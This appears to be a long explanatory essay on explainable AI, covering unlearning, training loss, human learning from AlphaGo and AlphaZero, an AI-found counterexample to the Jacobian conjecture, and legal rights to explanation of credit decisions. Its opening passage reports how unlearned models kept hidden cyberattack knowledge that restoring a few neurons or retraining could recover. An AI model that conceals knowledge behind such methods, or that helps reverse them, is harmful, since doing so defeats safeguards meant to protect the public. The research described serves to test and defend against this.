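A multiple-choice score can also make a failed repair look successful. Developers use "unlearning", a further round of training, to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models that were supposed to have unlearned material about cyberattacks. The standard test has 1,987 questions with four choices each, so guessing gets 25 percent right. Some models scored close to that, which suggests they had lost the knowledge.

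The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had got right before unlearning.

According to 凤凰网, the training had suppressed the answers in two main ways. Some methods disrupted the model's calculations whenever it read text about the subject. Others seemed to leave the calculations alone until the answer was nearly complete and then blocked it. In several models, the researchers restored some of the suppressed answers by returning a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state. In models made with two of the methods, reversing one internal change raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent.

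The unlearning methods that looked best on the standard test mostly worked by disruption, so a developer who chose a method by score would tend to pick one that hides knowledge well. "Hides" here describes the effect of the training and doesn't imply that the models were pretending.

Comparing the probabilities of the answers was enough to discover the problem, without reading any neurons. Deeb and Roger had already found something similar in 2024. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have lost, then tested them on other facts that couldn't be inferred from those. Accuracy returned to 88 percent of its original level. Reading the neurons helped explain how the knowledge had survived, which is useful for designing a better method.

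Blocking an answer may be good enough for a company that runs the model on its own computers and controls what users can do with it. It is much less safe when the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then change them.

Truly removing a fact is difficult partly because the model uses the same neurons for different facts. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons before the model got the fact wrong. When they did this for the fact that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model gave a plausible but false answer, Borges. Removing the "John" neuron to make a model forget a password-cracking tool might also damage its knowledge of the Bible.

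### Progress without understanding

Neural networks have become far more capable although nobody fully understands them, which is a serious problem for any claim that improvement requires understanding. Developers added data and computing power, tried many changes to the training procedure, and kept the ones that worked. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from a "much simpler and less interpretable process", training a model to predict a very large body of data.

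Pachocki published a record of how well OpenAI's models make such predictions before any further training. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of ½ and ¼, its loss on them is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. A lower loss is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

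METR analysed the record, which covers 13 models and uses text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The size of the acceleration is open to question. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test used little text and that the measure covers only the first stage of training. GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older, so most of OpenAI's progress in between must have come from later stages. Two broader measures of capability don't show the same break in trend. METR has suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use several tokens of output, according to Techkoll's *METR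 föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an ordinary cause for the acceleration. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up the first stage of training for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. That research presumably taught OpenAI a lot about how to train networks, but a company can know a lot about training without knowing how the trained network produces an answer.

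So developers can greatly raise a model's *average* performance without understanding the model. Samek and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that understanding makes improvement easier. But the record contains very little information about particular faults. Suppose the test text has a million tokens, and a new model gives the correct token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9 in ten places. Each of these adds 6.8 to the total loss, so the average rises by 0.000068. At the 2026 rate, general progress offsets that in less than four hours. If those ten places were where a shop's chatbot explains the refund policy, the chatbot would become worse at explaining it while its overall score improved.

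Developers can also fix particular faults by trial and error. If customers complain that the chatbot falsely promised refunds, developers can collect examples, train the model on correct answers and test it again. They may never learn what caused the false promises. This works when somebody notices the fault and the new test can distinguish a real repair from a superficial one. The shop owner should therefore test the chatbot with refund questions worded differently from the training examples, and with genuine refund requests, in case it has learned to refuse every request.

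Trial and error is less useful when a fault rarely shows in the output. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from mainly trying to understand networks fully to prioritising work that could soon help with safety, including tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Tracing the cause of one bad action requires far less than a full understanding of the network, but investigators still have to check that removing the cause stops the behaviour.

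## Learning from what a model has found

A model may have found something that people would like to know themselves. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised everyone watching, and the Go expert Fan Hui called it "not a human move". Samek and colleagues use the move as their example of learning from an AI system. They consider it the deciding move of the game, although nobody could tell at the time why AlphaGo had played it.

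A Go player studying one of AlphaGo's moves might want to learn *that* it was good, *why* it was good, or *how* AlphaGo found it. To learn that it was good, the player needs only the move and some reason to trust the program, such as its record of wins. Why it was good is a question about Go, and a strong player can work on it at a board without a computer. Only the question of how AlphaGo found the move requires looking inside the program.

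Samek and colleagues propose using explainable systems to extract what a model has learned, but in their own example, people learned from a system that nobody had explained. They are certain that professional Go players have adopted strategies from AlphaGo, which was a black box.

### What Go players learned

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how professional play changed. They collected 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a program stronger than any human, chose its own move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after its move and after the human's. The score for a human move was

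100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the human's move)

with both chances in percent. If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the human's gives 52, the score is 97. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and other superhuman programs appeared.

Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. The researchers counted a move as new if no earlier game in the collection had begun with the same sequence. After adjustment for the player and the stage of the game, new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones before the programs appeared and about 0.09 points lower afterwards.

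The improvement does not seem to come only from memorising the programs' moves, which would teach players that certain moves are good but not why. About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, and the other 60 percent improved too, though some of those could also have been memorised, from KataGo's second choice or another program's top choice. Moves 21 to 50 provide better evidence. They also improved, even though 99 percent of games had reached a sequence by move 21 that no earlier game contained, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply.

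Players probably improved partly by copying the program's moves. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied 749,190 moves and found that players improved most early in the game and that their moves came to match the program's suggestions more closely.

The essayist Henrik Karlsson notes that the improvement began about 18 months after people could first see AlphaGo's moves, when an open-source Go program called Leela Zero appeared. He draws on *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in which Shin and two colleagues analysed 1.3 million moves. Anyone could replay AlphaGo's published games, but with Leela Zero players could set up any position, try a move of their own and see how the program would answer it. Seeing published moves may not have been enough for players to improve without a way to test their own.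 They could do this testing without understanding anything about the network's weights.

The timing could also be a coincidence. Shin and colleagues compared play before and after the programs appeared and leave open whether the programs caused the improvement.

### Teaching chess from a network's activations

Go players had to work out their own lessons from the moves the programs played. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside a neural network for chess concepts that humans did not already have. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these estimates to compare continuations. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human chess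 concepts in the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each neuron in a layer. For a given position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one that the search had considered. They then looked for the v with the smallest total size for which

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

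Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse continuation, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. (A list of zeros would also satisfy this, so the search has to exclude it.)

Suppose the layer has two neurons. After one move, the better continuation gives activations of (3, 1) and the worse one gives (1, 2). After two moves, they give (2, 4) and (1, 1). The list (1, 0) works because it gives 3 against 1 and then 2 against 1. The list (0, 1) fails after the first move, where it gives 1 against 2. The better continuation therefore has more of whatever the first neuron represents after both moves. If a continuation works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

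Many lists found in this way represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This student had chosen the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained it on some positions that fit the concept and tested it on others. Students taught this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

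The researchers then compared the activations produced by 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They counted a concept as novel, and kept it, only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that were left, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original concepts would remain. A grandmaster might still know a concept that passed this test but rarely get the chance to play it.

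Four grandmasters tried to learn the concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

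| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains, two losses and a total of 11 extra puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. Luck alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against it is much weaker than it would be if the published standard error were right.

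A bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison, so the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept. The scoring may also have missed some learning, since players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

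In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king, so in one continuation White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, giving up the queen would lose. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster explained in ordinary chess terms why provoking the pawn was clever. The grandmaster then found AlphaZero's move in two of four new puzzles for this concept, after finding it in none of the four earlier ones.

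The grandmaster learned why the move was good without learning anything about AlphaZero's activations. Schut and colleagues had used the activations to choose the puzzles, and they admit that it isn't immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The experiments with student networks suggest that activations are a good way to choose which positions to teach. It is unknown whether this is also true for human students, because the grandmasters had no comparison group.

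### Proofs that people can check before they understand them

A chess player usually has to trust a program's evaluation of a move, since nobody can examine every possible reply. Mathematicians, by contrast, can check a proof line by line, whether a person or a program produced it.

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X in July 2026 that he had used the language model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't send two points that are close together to the same place. The conjecture was that the map then can't send *any* two points to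 the same place, and that polynomial formulas can reverse it.

Fable's map takes three numbers x, y and z to

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two take only slightly longer to work out. Anyone who remembers school algebra can therefore confirm that both points map to the same output, which breaks the conjecture. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, without needing to know how Fable had found the map.

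Even after this, the map looked like a "massive miracle" to the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote about it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The formulas have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero, but three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Choosing those coefficients at random would almost certainly never produce such a map.

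Mathematicians found a geometric explanation after the announcement, and Tao's version of it starts with multiplication. Someone can write the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) as a linear polynomial times a quadratic in three ways, depending on which factor they keep separate. A map that takes each such pair to its product therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But it doesn't send two *nearby* pairs to the same cubic. If the linear polynomial is close to t − 1, it has to come from the root near 1, because the roots near 2 and 3 are too far away. (An extra condition keeps the roots apart and rules out trivial changes, such as doubling one polynomial and halving the other.)

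The multiplication map already has the two properties that the conjecture said couldn't occur together. But it has too many dimensions, so Tao restricts it to a three-dimensional slice. For one kind of slice, polynomial formulas can describe all the remaining pairs with three ordinary coordinates, and the result is Fable's map in slightly different notation. Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why this works.

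Other explanations of the same result can be much shallower. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses some simple properties to explain which products of x, y and z appear in the map, but it can't explain their coefficients. Tao's construction produces the coefficients too.

None of this explains how Fable found the map, but mathematicians don't need it to. A bank's explanation of why its model refused a loan has to reflect how the model made the decision, whereas Tao's explanation only has to be right about polynomials. It would be just as good if Fable had reached the map by a completely different route, as it may have.

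The counterexample was easy to study because it fits on three lines. Long AI proofs are harder to study, and they arrive faster than people can read them. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. According to Beisbart, OpenAI claims that a system of 10,000 AI agents proved that these equations can break down, but disputes about the discovery remain.

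The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is only a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". Cornelißen (2026) summarises the argument in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*: famous problems used to be milestones because whoever solved one had usually found a new method. An AI company can now reach the milestone before any human understands the method. Collas (2026) similarly argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems are the "residue" of mathematical work and that human understanding is its real product.

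Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail to solve it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the differences between successive cubes. He then took the differences of those differences:

- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Differences again: 12, 18, 24
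- And again: 6, 6

He noticed that for nth powers the numbers always end up constant at n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This helped him understand polynomials better when he later studied them, though it didn't prove the theorem. If a machine had given him a finished proof, he would have known that the theorem was true but would have had none of this practice.

Gowers still didn't sign, because he doesn't think understanding has to be every mathematician's main goal. Some mostly want to solve problems and value understanding as a way to do it. He is also interested in how proofs come about, and his group at Cambridge has tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how humans do it. Language models now prove theorems without those insights, but he thinks the research is worth doing anyway.

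Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have previously changed their view of what counts as understanding. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that mathematicians may have to work together to understand what AI proofs mean, as they already do with some human proofs.

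The comparison is fair when it comes to the length of the proofs. But people wrote the parts of the classification, and presumably each author understood their own part. When an AI proof appears, possibly no human has understood any of it. Mathematicians can still come to understand it later, as they did with Fable's map, if enough of them want to spend their time explaining results that a machine has already proved.

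### Whether science can use black boxes

Scientists can rarely check a model's output as conclusively as mathematicians can check a proof. Samek and colleagues write that physicists, chemists and biologists want to find the "hidden laws of nature" rather than just predict quantities, and conclude that "only models which are explainable are useful" to these scientists.

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that this is too strong. It won the field's main competition in 2018, and its second version did so well in 2020 that a commentator quoted by Beisbart thought it could "herald a revolution in biology". A third version can predict the structures of a broader range of biological complexes. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, although nobody can follow every step the network takes to reach a prediction.

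A black-box model can help people learn why something happens, even when the model itself remains unexplained. For example, a model may correctly predict a protein's shape without explaining what makes the protein fold that way. A biologist can still use the shape to study a patient's mutation that stops the protein from working. If the predicted shape shows that the mutation is exactly where another molecule has to attach, the biologist has a possible reason for the failure and can test it in the laboratory.

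The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to describe, rather than the model's opacity. She compares two deep neural networks, one that recognises skin cancer from photographs and one that predicts people's sexual orientation from their faces. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer. There is much less evidence connecting facial structure with sexual orientation, and the second network might be using hairstyles, glasses or camera angles.

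The pneumonia research supports Sullivan's argument. The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death was easy to read, but anyone who took it as a fact about the disease would have been wrong. Understanding the rule required knowing how hospitals treated asthmatic patients, and the model didn't contain that information.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that Sullivan's claim depends on what "understanding" means. If it means only knowing that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, an opaque network may be enough. If it means being able to explain why one mole is dangerous and another is harmless, people need to know which differences the network detected, and its opacity limits how much they can learn about them.

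Räz and Beisbart seem right about explanation, and opacity also makes it harder to collect the evidence that Sullivan asks for. A doctor who knows that a network relies on the irregular edge of a mole can study whether irregular edges are connected with cancer, but knowing only that the network is usually right gives the doctor no particular connection to study. In the pneumonia case, people could question the asthma rule because they could read it. Sullivan's main point still holds, because even a doctor who can read the model has to do the study.

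Another philosopher, Eamon Duede, pointed out in 2023 that scientists often use an opaque model only to suggest an idea, which they then justify by other means. The model's opacity does little harm in these cases. The Jacobian counterexample fits this description well, as does the biologist who tests a suspected mutation in the laboratory.

Sometimes researchers can turn what a network has learned into a law that people can read. Beisbart mentions work by Lemos and colleagues in 2023, who trained a network on the movements of the Sun, planets and moons. They then searched for a short formula that behaved like the trained network, and arrived at Newton's law of gravitation:

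force = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. This is close to what Samek and colleagues hope for, and astronomers can test such a formula on new orbits without relying on the network. But physicists have known this law for centuries and recognised it immediately. Knowing when to stop searching would be harder if the true law were unfamiliar or no short formula existed.

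Mario Krenn, who researches AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, worries about that kind of case. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins, quotes his prediction that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

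Krenn worries about AI-generated designs that people can't explain, as well as about opaque networks. Suppose an AI system designs a detector with 500 mirrors at irregular distances that is twice as sensitive as the best human design. Physicists would know the position of every mirror and could measure the improvement, but they might have no idea why the arrangement works. Examining the network that designed it might help, or they might only find another calculation they can't follow.

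Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Tao did something similar when he separated the properties that a counterexample needs and built towards each one. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. Been Kim, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero study, hopes to teach people at least some of what networks have learned. But science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A grandmaster who learns to find the right move reliably has gained something valuable even if he can't explain it, whereas a physicist also has to explain a method to colleagues.

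## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

The last of the four reasons concerns people affected by a model's decisions. Samek and colleagues claim that "only explainable AI systems" can show someone why a bank refused them a loan, and that European law gives people a right to ask.

The supposed right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016, but it only began to apply in May 2018, so in 2017 nobody had yet used the right. Lawyers were already arguing about whether the right existed, and the EU's highest court didn't answer that question until 2025.

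### The wording of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly serious way. A company can still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, the company must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't list an explanation among these safeguards.

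The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, which includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals, the introductory passages of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but don't create duties by themselves.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR are binding and require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Under Articles 13 and 14, companies must provide this information when they obtain people's data. Under Article 15, people can ask for it at any time.

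Samek and colleagues relied on the paper in which Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman concluded from these provisions that the GDPR created a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in a 2017 paper that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They distinguished this from an explanation of how a system works in general. Under Articles 13 and 14, a company has to inform people before it has decided anything about them, so it can only describe how the system works. Article 15 uses the same words, so they inferred that it requires no more. Legislators had also considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text, but left it in a non-binding recital.

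The point about the recital is strong, but the one about Article 15 is weaker, because someone can make a request under Article 15 after a refusal, when the company has a particular decision to explain. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles also objected that explaining how a system works is hard to separate from explaining an individual decision. An applicant who knows exactly how a bank's fixed scoring system works and what data it used can work out the reasons for their own result.

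### When a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan.

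A lender had refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about it, the agency gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

If SCHUFA was right about that, nobody could have been made to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA would have had no duty to because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU avoided this result by treating the score itself as a decision whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

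The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. A credit agency in SCHUFA's position must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions to produce such scores.

People can still argue about how strongly a lender must rely on a score for it to count as a decision in the court's sense. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score clearly determines the outcome. If its loan officers review each case and accept 40 of the 100, the score probably isn't a decision, and the applicants the bank refuses may have no right to an explanation under Article 22.

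### What a company has to explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer, CK, who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract by a mobile operator in Austria because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated *very good* credit. Neither the statement about weighting nor the score explained the refusal.

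An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had to tell CK more, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling thought the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to determine what information she should get. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the formula against them.

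The CJEU chose a different standard, holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and its result in their case. That settles the main point against Wachter and her colleagues. The court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it.

A company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step doesn't meet this duty, because most people couldn't use either. The company also can't refuse to explain by arguing that its calculations are too complex.

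Full comprehension is therefore the wrong standard for this purpose, but the ruling still puts pressure on companies that use black boxes. The agency has to know which facts mattered before it can select the right ones for CK, and the words "actually applied" mean that a merely plausible explanation is not enough.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. It left that for the Austrian court to decide.

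Companies can no longer refuse people access to information just by citing trade secrets. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law doesn't permit such a rule. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court would have to review SCHUFA's refusal to give OQ any of its weights in the same way.

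CK still can't easily check what the agency tells her. The Austrian judges worried that a company could give false information if nobody could verify it. The CJEU confirmed that she can check her own data, and that the agency has to explain why the "very good" score differed from the one behind the refusal. The court didn't give her a right to other people's scores, so in practice she depends on an authority or a court to test the explanation, and they need someone who knows how.

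### The right in the AI Act

The GDPR right has a large gap, because it covers only decisions that a company makes without real human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains another right to explanation that doesn't have this limit. Its wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers anyone affected by a decision that an organisation made on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

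Article 86 covers the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's credit and those used in employment, education and law enforcement. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it should matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing a model's score. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

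This right appears to have applied since August 2, 2026, although it is hard to be sure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave that starting date before the EU changed the timetable. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the duties for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. The regulation postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date stayed the same.

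Two other provisions may leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to. The postponed sections include the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council also exempted high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply in December 2027, unless their design changes significantly after that. Every credit model that a bank uses in December 2026 was on the market before that date. Read literally, the exemption means that an applicant whom a bank refuses today can't rely on Article 86, and may still be unable to in 2028 if the bank keeps the same model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, August 2, 2030.

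An applicant's lawyer could reply that Annex III already lists credit assessment, and that legislators wrote the exemption to spare companies the cost of redesigning and certifying their systems, neither of which is needed to explain a refusal. This is a fair argument about the exemption's purpose, but the exemption's wording covers the whole Act, and the question remains open.

The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive may help loan applicants sooner. It gives them a right to a clear explanation and human review of their credit assessment when automated processing played *any* part in it. National laws based on the directive were due to apply from November 20, 2026, and would cover many of the applicants waiting for Article 86 to apply.

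### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or a score that was too low. A typical acceptable reason is that the applicant's credit card balances are too high compared with the cards' limits.

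The official commentary on Regulation B advises against giving more than about four reasons. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason even if it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against them, the notice has to mention it. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor matters, or even in which direction, and can just list "length of residence."

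In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, took the view that lenders may not use a complex model if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from the government's sample form when the real reason isn't on it. If a model penalised someone for where they shop, giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague.

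These circulars give the bureau's interpretation of the law, which new leaders can quickly abandon. In May 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Applicants and lenders would be wise to rely on the Act and Regulation B, which require lenders to give specific reasons whether or not the bureau keeps its two circulars. Neither the Act nor the regulation exempts lenders whose models are hard to understand.

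### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose an applicant earns €35,000 a year, owes €12,000 and has been in the same job for three years. The bank calculates, with money in thousands of euros,

score = income − ½ × debt + 2 × years in job

and lends to anyone with at least 40 points. The applicant gets 35 − 6 + 6 = 35, so the bank refuses.

The bank could give the applicant *a list of the main factors*, as an American lender would. The commentary on Regulation B lets a lender find them by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or among all applicants. Suppose the points are as follows.

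| Factor | This applicant | Just qualified | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 35 | 38 | 36 |
| Debt | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| Years in job | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 35 | 40 | 46 |

Compared with people who just qualified, the applicant lost 3 points on income and 2 on debt, so the bank would list income and then debt as its reasons for refusal. Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost 6 points on years in the job, 4 on debt and 1 on income, so the bank would list years in the job first and income last. Both lists are accurate, but they would give the applicant different ideas of what counted against them. If the model were a network whose inputs interact, the inputs' separate effects wouldn't simply add up, and the bank would also have to choose how to divide the lost points among them.

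*A counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different result: "with €5,000 more income you would have been accepted." Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed such explanations with Chris Russell, in the same year that they denied the legal right to any. They thought companies should provide counterfactuals anyway. A computer searches for altered data x′ that make the following quantity small:

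λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f is the model's score, y′ is the score the applicant needs and d measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ is large enough that x′ reaches the required score. To compare euros with years, the computer divides each change by the typical spread of that input.

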